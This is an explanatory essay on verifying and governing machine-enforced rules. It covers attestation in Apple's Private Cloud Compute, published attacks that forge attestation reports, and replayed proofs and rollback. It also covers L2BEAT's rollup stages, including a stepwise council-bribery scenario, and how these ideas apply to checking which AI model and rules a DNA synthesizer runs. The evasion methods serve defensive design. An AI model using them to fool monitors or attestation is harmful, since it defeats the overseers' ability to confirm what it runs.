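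Apple introduced attestation for ordinary users in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. These servers must read the user's data to answer a request, so encrypting the data in transit is not enough to keep it private. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a user's device sends data only to servers that prove their software is on a public list.

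### How a device checks a server

Each server has a Secure Enclave, a security processor that guards private keys which nobody can copy or extract. The exchange works as follows:

1. Apple photographs the server's components, seals it and checks it again at the data center, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then certifies the server's hardware keys.
2. When the server starts, it loads only code that Apple has signed, and it measures that code by computing hashes.
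3. Apple lists the measurements of every release in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry without detection.
4. A device with a request receives a list of available servers. It checks their certificates and signed measurements, and looks for a matching release in the log.
5. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it.

Transparency logs often use a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Someone who has this final hash can check that an entry is in the log using about log₂ *n* other hashes, where *n* is the number of entries. For a million entries, that is about 20 hashes. Changing an old entry would change the final hash. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so those people need to compare what they see. Apple's *Security research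 on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency and a bounty of up to $100,000 for finding a way to run unattested code.

The log makes Apple's changes visible but does not limit them. Apple signs the server software and writes the program on the user's device that checks it. In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers, and *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* emphasizes that Apple keeps complete control of the software there. PCC doesn't address capture, because one company controls the whole amendment channel by design.

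The log also doesn't guarantee advance warning of a change. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, so a release could handle requests for weeks before outsiders can read its code. The parties to a safety agreement should reverse this order by publishing an update, collecting the required signatures and waiting out the timelock before machines accept the new log entry.

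### From the agreed text to the running machine

Suppose inspectors for the DNA agreement want to know whether a synthesizer applies the risk bound that the parties adopted last month. Attestation covers only some of the links between the agreed text and the machine:

| Link | What can go wrong | What attestation shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed text to formal specification | The formal version is looser than the text | Nothing |
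| Formal specification to compiled rule set | Someone compiles a different rule set | Nothing, though a reproducible build would help |
| Compiled rule set to measured program | The program reads rules or settings from an unmeasured file | Whatever the measurement includes |
| Measured program to the model it governs | The machine checks one AI model and runs another | The right model, if the measurement includes it and the program can load no other |
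| Earlier proof to the present moment | The proof is old, or the machine has since changed its software | The state at the time of signing, if the proof answers a new challenge |

Outsiders have found gaps in the middle links at PCC. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that researchers cannot reproduce Apple's builds, so they cannot confirm that the published source matches the software. They also sent the live service an access token with its signature blanked out. The service accepted it, even though the published source contains a check that should have rejected it. The harm was limited because a request also needs a second, valid token.

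Dittmar and colleagues think the check was inactive, but they don't establish why. A setting could disable such a check, and Apple's security guide has a chapter on properties that operators can configure at runtime, according to a list of its contents captured by ConductAtlas. In the DNA agreement, a similar setting could switch off a screening step that everyone had seen in the source code. To prevent this, the measurement would have to include such settings, or the program would have to ignore any that weaken the rules.

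Even a complete measurement identifies a program without showing that it behaves well. For *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built two programs that process photographs and put both in a model of a transparency log. Both programs passed the same attestation checks and returned identical images for 27 photographs. One also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, from which they could reconstruct the program's 64 × 64 pixel input almost perfectly. This added little processing time, so response times would probably not have revealed it. The experiment did not use Apple's servers and is not evidence that Apple keeps users' photographs.

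A synthesizer would also pass if it ran a verifier that appears in the log but contains a hidden exemption. Formal verification can help, because a proof can show that a program has a property and attestation can show that a machine runs that program.

### Which AI model is running

An audit of an AI model is useful to inspectors only if the machine runs the model that the auditor tested. An auditor could sign the test results together with a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The machine would then attest to the same hash. Apple already protects PCC's model files and code in the same way.

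Public announcements are a poor substitute for proof of what a machine is running. Dittmar and colleagues found that Private Cloud Compute used the same model in all their experiments from December 2025 to early March 2026, despite the announcement of a new one in January.

Petrie and Aarne also describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on using trusted hardware to produce a credible record of a model's training. This work was at an early stage in 2025. That August, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warned that Mithril's tool, AICert, was still in development and should not be used in production.

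Even slight retraining changes a model's hash, so the parties would have to decide which changes require a new audit. The measurement should also cover the model's instructions and tools, because new ones may make the model more dangerous without changing the hash.

### Old proofs and superseded rules

A synthesizer could keep a copy of an old report and show it to inspectors after changing its software. To prevent this, the inspectors send the machine a long random number that it must include in the signed report. A report prepared earlier could not contain that number.

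Inspectors may not be able to choose the number themselves. According to enclaive, a company that sells security software for cloud computing, AWS and Google let customers supply their own number for attestation on AMD processors, but on Microsoft's Azure the host generates it. If a synthesizer's owner controlled the host, inspectors would need another way to link the report to their challenge. Inspectors must also check the number in the reply. When Apple attests its own devices, it verifies the other properties before certifying them but includes the freshness code without validating it, so whoever asked for the certificate has to check it.

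A fresh report may still come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A client could verify a legitimate server but then send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. In the DNA agreement, a laboratory might use one compliant synthesizer to answer challenges meant for another.

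Rollback protection, as in the proposals for AI chips, stops a machine from reloading the old rules after the inspection. It relies on a protected counter that only increases and holds the lowest version number the machine may load. Inspectors need to see this minimum as well as the current version, because a machine running version 9 with a minimum of 7 can still return to version 7. AMD's attestation reports contain both numbers, but only for the processor's firmware and microcode, so the rule set would need its own counter.

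With such a counter, the parties can restore an earlier rule only by approving it again under a higher number, with the signatures and delay that any amendment requires. But the counter doesn't force a machine to install updates. The expiring versions and licences proposed for AI chips are meant to do that. An entry in a log of every past release shows only that the parties once approved that program, so inspectors would also need a signed statement of which entry is now in force.

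### How often to check

Repeated challenges are good at catching a machine that often runs old rules. If it does so for a fraction *f* of the time, and inspectors challenge it at *n* independent random moments, the chance that it escapes detection is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

A synthesizer that uses old rules 10 percent of the time has about a 4 percent chance of passing all 30 checks. This assumes it cannot switch to the current rules before answering, so inspectors must set a deadline shorter than the time it takes to reload the software.

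Occasional cheating is much harder to catch. A laboratory that needs one forbidden sequence might run the old rules for only one hour in a year, and one random check a day would have about a 96 percent chance of missing it. Protection against rollback is therefore more important for the DNA agreement than frequent checking.

Apple avoids gaps between checks by requiring attestation for each request. A server with unlisted software receives no data it can read, so Apple gains nothing by running it. But a laboratory that owns a synthesizer can write its own orders, and it loses nothing if other customers refuse to send theirs. The parties would need to control something else that the machine requires, such as a licence that must be renewed regularly.

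### Attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation is useful only while nobody can forge the hardware's signatures. In 2025 researchers published three inexpensive attacks on widely used server processors. All three required physical access to the machine. Two more followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Products affected | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Under €50 |
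| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX, AMD's protected virtual machines | Low, for a small device |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Software only |

The Intel and AMD products in the table are supposed to protect programs and data even from whoever operates the server. Researchers used the Battering RAM attack to extract sensitive information from such servers, and KU Leuven notes that the attack leaves no trace. The devices for Battering RAM and WireTap cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

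TEE.fail is the most worrying of the 2025 attacks for an AI agreement. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained attestation keys from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date, which let them sign false reports for computers with no protection. They also ran GPU workloads outside the protected environment while passing NVIDIA's attestation. Earlier work had estimated that equipment similar to theirs cost about $170,000.

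Intel maintains that physical attacks like *TEE.fail* (2025) are outside what its products are meant to prevent. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it could not update the memory encryption in its current processors.

Intel's position is reasonable for customers who trust the data center's operator. But in an AI agreement, the operator may be the party the others suspect, and it can open its own servers in private. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain services, which use trusted hardware so that users don't have to trust operators.

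In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestation reports on Intel TDX. They exploited the same freshness problem inside the machine, where the memory encryption does not guarantee that data is current, so a processor can accept old contents as new. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a way to forge reports on AMD SEV-SNP with software alone, so physical security would not be enough to stop it.

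### Proving where the machine is

One response is to attest to a machine's location as well as its software. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking attestation to a known data center. According to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, the design combines evidence from the chip's manufacturer with evidence from the data center's operator. *Mind the Gap* also reports that Intel has announced its own scheme against physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting reports only from listed processors in secure places, which would limit the use of a stolen key.

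Apple's expansion to Google Cloud relies on two of the affected technologies, Intel TDX and NVIDIA's GPU protections. Apple keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of the hardware there. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it bases attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers, so an attacker would have to defeat more than one. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer of 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's.

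An AI agreement could copy the ledger and the separate suppliers, but an operator that might cheat should not vouch for its own building. The parties could put the machines on a neutral site or station inspectors from several states with them. InfoQ mentions a commercial form of outside vouching, with the certificate company DigiCert providing attestation independent of Google's.

### Machines that never report

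Attestation covers only the machines that take part. Even if every registered synthesizer proves that it runs the current rules, inspectors learn nothing about unregistered ones. PCC avoids this problem because a user's device sends data only to servers that attest.

For AI chips, the gap could last for years, until new designs replace older chips that lack the necessary hardware. Someone could also divert new chips before a factory adds a separate guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne point out that building the processor into the main chip would make this harder but would require more help from the manufacturer.

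The parties would therefore need an inventory that does not depend on the machines' own reports. They could compare manufacturers' production records with the list of registered machines and investigate any machine missing from the list. Inspections and records of electricity use might reveal a large hidden data center, but probably not a single synthesizer.

Registered machines can also fail to answer a challenge, usually because of an ordinary fault. If 10,000 machines each have a 0.1 percent chance of missing a daily challenge this way, inspectors will see about ten failures a day. They could allow a second attempt within an hour. If that fails too, the machine should stop automatically, like an AI chip without a current licence, until someone examines it.

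## L2BEAT's stages and the grading of unilateral upgrade power

Attestation can prove which rules a machine is running, but not who has the power to replace them. L2BEAT, an independent research group, grades that power for rollups, which are blockchains that process their own transactions and settle them on Ethereum, where a contract holds users' funds. The rollup's operators regularly post a state root, a hash that summarizes everyone's balances, and the contract pays out withdrawals that match it. Someone who can make the contract accept a false state root, or who can replace the contract's code, may be able to take all the funds it holds.

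A proof system guards against false state roots. In an optimistic rollup, the contract accepts a state root unless someone submits a fraud proof against it during a challenge period. In a zero-knowledge rollup, every state root needs a proof that it is correct. The proof system does roughly what a verifier does for an AI specification, and L2BEAT's grade depends mainly on who can overrule the proof system.

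### What each stage requires

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* currently requires a Stage 0 rollup to call itself a rollup, post its state roots and transaction data on Ethereum, publish software that can reconstruct its records, and have a working proof system. If it uses fraud proofs, at least five outsiders must be able to submit them. Its operators may still be able to overrule the proofs.

Stage 1 requires that, bugs aside, no one can block a withdrawal indefinitely or force through an invalid one without compromising at least 75 percent of a security council. The council needs at least eight members with public names or pseudonyms. Anyone else who can upgrade the rollup must give users at least seven days to leave first.

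At Stage 2, anyone can submit a fraud proof, and users have at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted upgrade takes effect, even if a DAO has approved it. The council can act immediately only on errors that are provable on the blockchain, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. OP Labs' *The Endgame for Decentralization in the OP Ecosystem is Stage 2* quotes Buterin's original version of this rule, under which no group may override bug-free code, "even unanimously".

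L2BEAT counts several signers from one organization as one member. Suppose an upgrade needs approval from six of eight signers, and one company controls three of them. The company and three others can approve it, so L2BEAT would count this arrangement as four of six entities, which fails on both size and threshold. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* adds that at least 26 percent of the members must be independent of the rollup's core team, just enough for outsiders to block an upgrade under a 75 percent threshold.

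### The reclassification of 2025

In late 2024, about 120 projects operated as rollups or as similar chains that keep their data outside Ethereum. According to Bankless, most had no proof system and only six had a proper council. L2BEAT's founder complained in a talk, *Real State of L2s*, that many projects' "data availability committee" might be just a server in a basement.

Since 19 June 2025, L2BEAT has moved any project that lacks a working proof system or an adequate guarantee of data availability to a category called "Other", under the rules in *The Recategorization*. Only 26 of the 136 projects it reviewed kept their status. By August 2025 eight rollups had reached Stage 1: Arbitrum One, Starknet, Base, Optimism, Unichain, Scroll, Ink and Kinto. Six had recently upgraded to meet stricter requirements, so the grade seems to have influenced developers.

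Few rollups have moved to a higher stage since. Seidl (2026), in *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?*, still found only a handful at Stage 1 and very few at Stage 2 in May 2026. Kinto has lost its Stage 1 grade.

Some users stayed with the downgraded projects. In April 2026, L2BEAT's *Value Secured* listed $7.9 billion under the "Other" category, about a fifth of the total. Most of the rest was in two Stage 1 rollups, Arbitrum One and Base, which together held $26 billion.

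### Four council members who do nothing

The stricter requirements came partly from a flaw that L2BEAT found in its own grading of Optimism's main rollup. The Optimism Foundation could switch off the fraud proof system in an emergency and fall back on state roots that only the Foundation could propose or challenge. In June 2024 L2BEAT accepted this at Stage 1, because ten of the 13 members of the security council could reverse a false state root. L2BEAT's *Stages update* later described how the Foundation could have got around them:

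1. Switch off the open fraud proof system.
2. Bribe four council members to do nothing.
3. Propose a false state root.
4. Wait seven days for the challenge period to end.
5. Withdraw all the funds.

With four members silent, only nine could sign, one short of the ten they needed. A higher threshold would have made the attack easier, because if all 13 had to sign, the Foundation would have needed to bribe only one member.

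Inaction is also probably easier to buy than a signature. A council member who signs off on a theft leaves evidence, but one who fails to answer for a week can claim to have been ill or traveling. The right threshold for a safeguard therefore depends on what happens if nobody acts. A high threshold protects users when a dangerous change needs the council's approval, but it helps the attacker when the change takes effect unless the council cancels it.

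L2BEAT found a similar weakness at ZKsync Era, where an administrator could add a filter that blocked chosen transactions, and a minority of the council could stop the others from removing it. One remedy is to let a few council members take protective actions. At Starknet, three of the 12 members can process transactions that the operator refuses, so censorship would succeed only if at least ten members did not act.

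L2BEAT announced its stricter Stage 1 rule in January 2025 and gave projects six months to comply. Optimism's developers responded with an upgrade that removed a permissioned role so that the software would keep meeting the Stage 1 criteria, as Kelvin explained in *Upgrade 16 Proposal*.

### If the council walks away

Starknet's solution relies on three members being willing and able to step in. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*, a proposal from late 2025, points out that they would have to run demanding proving software at short notice, and that nobody had specified how a censored user should contact them. Kinto had made its council members the only people who could challenge a false state root. L2BEAT saw more projects using their councils in this way to reach Stage 1, and less interest in improving proof systems.

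It therefore proposed requiring Stage 1 rollups to keep users safe even if the council became permanently inactive. Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet and Ink already met this requirement. Scroll did not, because a small group could pause the chain indefinitely and only council members could restart it. A pause that expires automatically would solve that problem.

The only reply on the forum argued that the test was too demanding for Stage 1. It suggested moving the test to Stage 2 and the current Stage 2 requirements to a new Stage 3. L2BEAT's published requirements do not include the test.

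Ossification, meaning that nobody can change the code any more, removes the need for a council. The thread list in L2BEAT's *Methodology & Framework* shows that L2BEAT has asked for feedback on an announcement about ossification and that the discussion was still active in October 2026.

Aztec, a privacy-focused rollup, illustrates the choice. In June 2026 its members voted to give up ownership of the rollup's contract, which froze the code and earned it Stage 2, the top grade for decentralization, as The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership* reports. The same month, attackers robbed two abandoned Aztec products that were separate from the new rollup. They took about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect. Halborn's *The Aztec Connect Hack* (2026) notes that its developers could no longer fix it, because they had given up their keys. Days later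 the attackers exploited a bug in an older payments product and took about $2.2 million. The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026) describes that product as an immutable Stage 2 rollup.

L2BEAT acknowledges this limit in its explainer, *The Stages Framework* (2025). The stages measure how much power insiders have, and a team can easily launch a Stage 2 rollup that is very unsafe.

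### Capture against deadlock

Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, offers a way to decide how much power a council should have. He assumes that each member has an independent 10 percent chance of being "broken". A broken member signs things they should refuse and refuses things they should sign. The probability that at least *j* of *n* members are broken is the sum, for *i* from *j* to *n*, of

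C(*n*, *i*) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members from *n*. If a decision needs *k* signatures, *k* broken members can capture the council, and *n* − *k* + 1 can deadlock it.

For a council in which four of seven must sign, both numbers are four, so capture and deadlock are equally likely. Where six of eight must sign, capture takes six broken members and deadlock takes three. The last column adds something that Buterin's calculation leaves out, a 1 percent chance of a single cause that compromises everyone:

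| Council | Capture | Deadlock | Capture with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 1.27% |
| 6 of 8 | 0.0023% | 3.8% | 1.002% |

If members are independent, moving from the first council to the second makes capture about 117 times less likely and deadlock 14 times more likely. With the common cause included, the same move reduces the risk of capture by only about a fifth, and the common cause accounts for more than 99.7 percent of the larger council's capture risk. The thefts from Bybit and Drift suggest that such causes deserve more attention than the threshold. Buterin recognizes that members can collude or be compromised by the same hack, and regards outside members as a partial remedy.

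### When a proof system should outrank its council

Buterin next adds a proof system that fails with probability *q*. At Stage 0, the 4-of-7 council can overrule it, so the rollup fails whenever that council does. At Stage 2, the council has no say, and the rollup fails whenever the proof system does. At Stage 1, it fails if the 6-of-8 council is captured, or if the proof system fails while the council is deadlocked and cannot correct it. The three probabilities of failure are:

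- Stage 0: 0.27%
- Stage 1: 0.0023% + 3.8% × *q*
- Stage 2: *q*

If *q* is 1 percent, Stage 1 fails about 0.04 percent of the time, much less often than Stage 0 or Stage 2. Stage 1 fails less often than Stage 0 when *q* is below about 7.1 percent, and Stage 2 fails less often than Stage 1 only when *q* is below about 0.0024 percent, or one in 41,000.

Buterin concludes that Stage 0 is almost never justified and that developers should start at Stage 1. He also warns against rushing to Stage 2, especially if that takes effort away from improving the proof system. The proof system should take precedence over the council once it alone is less likely to fail than the two combined.

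If a common cause has a 1 percent chance of compromising the whole council, Stage 2 becomes the better choice once *q* is below about 1.04 percent, a threshold more than 400 times higher than without the common cause. When council members' failures are closely linked, the case for taking power away from the council can therefore be strong even if the proof system is far from perfect.

But *q* can rise after the code is frozen. The thefts from Aztec's old products happened during what The Block calls one of the worst periods for such attacks, amid advances in AI. A proof system that seemed safe enough for Stage 2 in 2022 may not withstand today's bug-finding tools, and nobody can return a frozen rollup to Stage 1.

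The main objection Buterin hears to starting at Stage 1 is that six of eight members may be too slow to fix a critical bug. He proposes letting any one member delay withdrawals for a week or two in an emergency. But in his model there is a 57 percent chance that at least one of the eight members is broken, so someone would probably misuse this power. Users could tolerate that if no member could repeat the delay. L2BEAT similarly requires that when outside groups can pause a Stage 1 rollup, their pauses expire and are followed by a cooldown period.

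### A formal test for unilateral alteration

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a test for high-risk automated systems in general, while L2BEAT's reviewers look for dangerous powers in one kind of system. An analyst chooses one protected action, such as signing a document, and lists every route by which someone could make it happen, including updates, key recovery and maintenance modes. For each route, the analyst lists the trust domains whose cooperation it needs. A trust domain is everything under common control, so three approvers who answer to the same administrator count once. The analyst then removes any list that contains all of a shorter one, which leaves the smallest groups that can cause the action.

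In the example, a signing appliance has three trust domains. The first issues commands, the second checks and signs them, and the third installs updates. Signing normally requires the first two. But the third can install maintenance firmware and sign with it, bypassing the check. The smallest groups that can sign are therefore the first two domains together and the third alone.

Wu and colleagues then set four conditions for calling a check independent of some group *U*:

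1. *U* cannot alter the check by itself.
2. *U* cannot by itself supply everything the check needs in order to accept.
3. *U* cannot disable the check by itself while the action remains possible.
4. Every route to the action, for anyone, passes through the check.

*U* fails the first condition if at least one change to the system affects security and requires only trust domains that belong to *U*. This applies whether the change tightens or loosens the check. A separate test covers weakening, which includes opening a new route to the action, removing the check or a veto from a route, making the check accept something new, or reducing the number of independent parties a route needs.

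This definition of weakening is broader than one based only on what the enforcer accepts. It would count a lower quorum as a weakening on the day it took effect, before anyone used it to change a safety rule. It also helps explain the Optimism case, where the Foundation could weaken the system alone by switching off the fraud proofs. It could then take the money if four council members stayed silent.

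The delivery company would fail the second condition if it supplied every figure that the vehicle's verifier relies on.

Wu and colleagues analyze the protocol of Havenlon, the security company they work for. The protocol's ordinary route needs five trust domains, but replacing a certificate opens a route that needs only three. They do not establish whether an installed system has other ways around the check. Their method can only assess powers the analyst has listed, and it does not measure how likely the trust domains are to collude or fail together.

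### A grade for an AI specification

A grade for an enforced AI specification would have to cover the whole amendment channel. Suppose the DNA agreement has five parties and the following rules:

| What can change | Smallest group that can loosen it | Smallest group that can block a repair | Notice before a looser version applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk bound | 4 parties | 2 parties | 30 days |
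| Verifier | 3 parties | 3 parties | 14 days |
| List of dangerous sequences | The institute that maintains it | The same institute | None |
| List of signers | 5 parties | 1 party | 30 days |

The agreement as a whole deserves no better grade than the third row, where one institute can act alone and without notice, even though the parties might advertise the first row, with its four signatures and 30 days' notice. The last row has the opposite problem from the third, since one party can keep an absent or compromised signer on the list.

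The assessment should also record what happens if the approvers do nothing, which suppliers and advisers they share, how well the verifier has held up under attack, and how many of the relevant machines it covers. A single combined grade would hide the choice between capture and deadlock. An agreement that lets one party loosen the rules could get the same middling grade as an agreement that lets one party block every repair.

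L2BEAT's grades hide differences of this kind. Ink and OP Mainnet both reached Stage 1, but in April 2026 about 91 percent of the value on Ink depended on additional trust assumptions, such as those of an outside bridge, compared with 18 percent on OP Mainnet. A proposal called *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)* would measure which protections users' assets actually have. The same exit window can also give users different amounts of time to leave. Facet's *Beyond Stage 2* calculates that a 30-day window may shrink to about 23 days for someone whose tokens unlock weekly and disappear for someone whose tokens unlock quarterly.

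Grading each property separately would hide less than a single overall grade does. *Protocol Maturity and Ossification Framework* would classify each property of Ethereum itself as active, stabilizing, a candidate for ossification or ossified. The DNA agreement could similarly freeze the rule that no single party may loosen the bound, while leaving the list of dangerous sequences open to additions.

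The top of L2BEAT's scale would also need changing. A Stage 2 council can act immediately when two proof systems disagree, because the rollup's code defines one correct answer and at least one system must be wrong. Two AI verifiers that use the same false world model would agree and still approve a dangerous system. Evidence of the mistake would come from outside the verifiers, perhaps from a laboratory or a hospital. The top grade for an AI agreement should therefore still allow emergency tightening based on such evidence.

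The parties would also have to decide who controls the grading criteria. L2BEAT has revised its own several times since 2023. That does little harm while the grades only inform people. But if the synthesizers loaded any verifier with a certain grade, whoever wrote the criteria could change what the machines accept, so the criteria would need a row in the table too.
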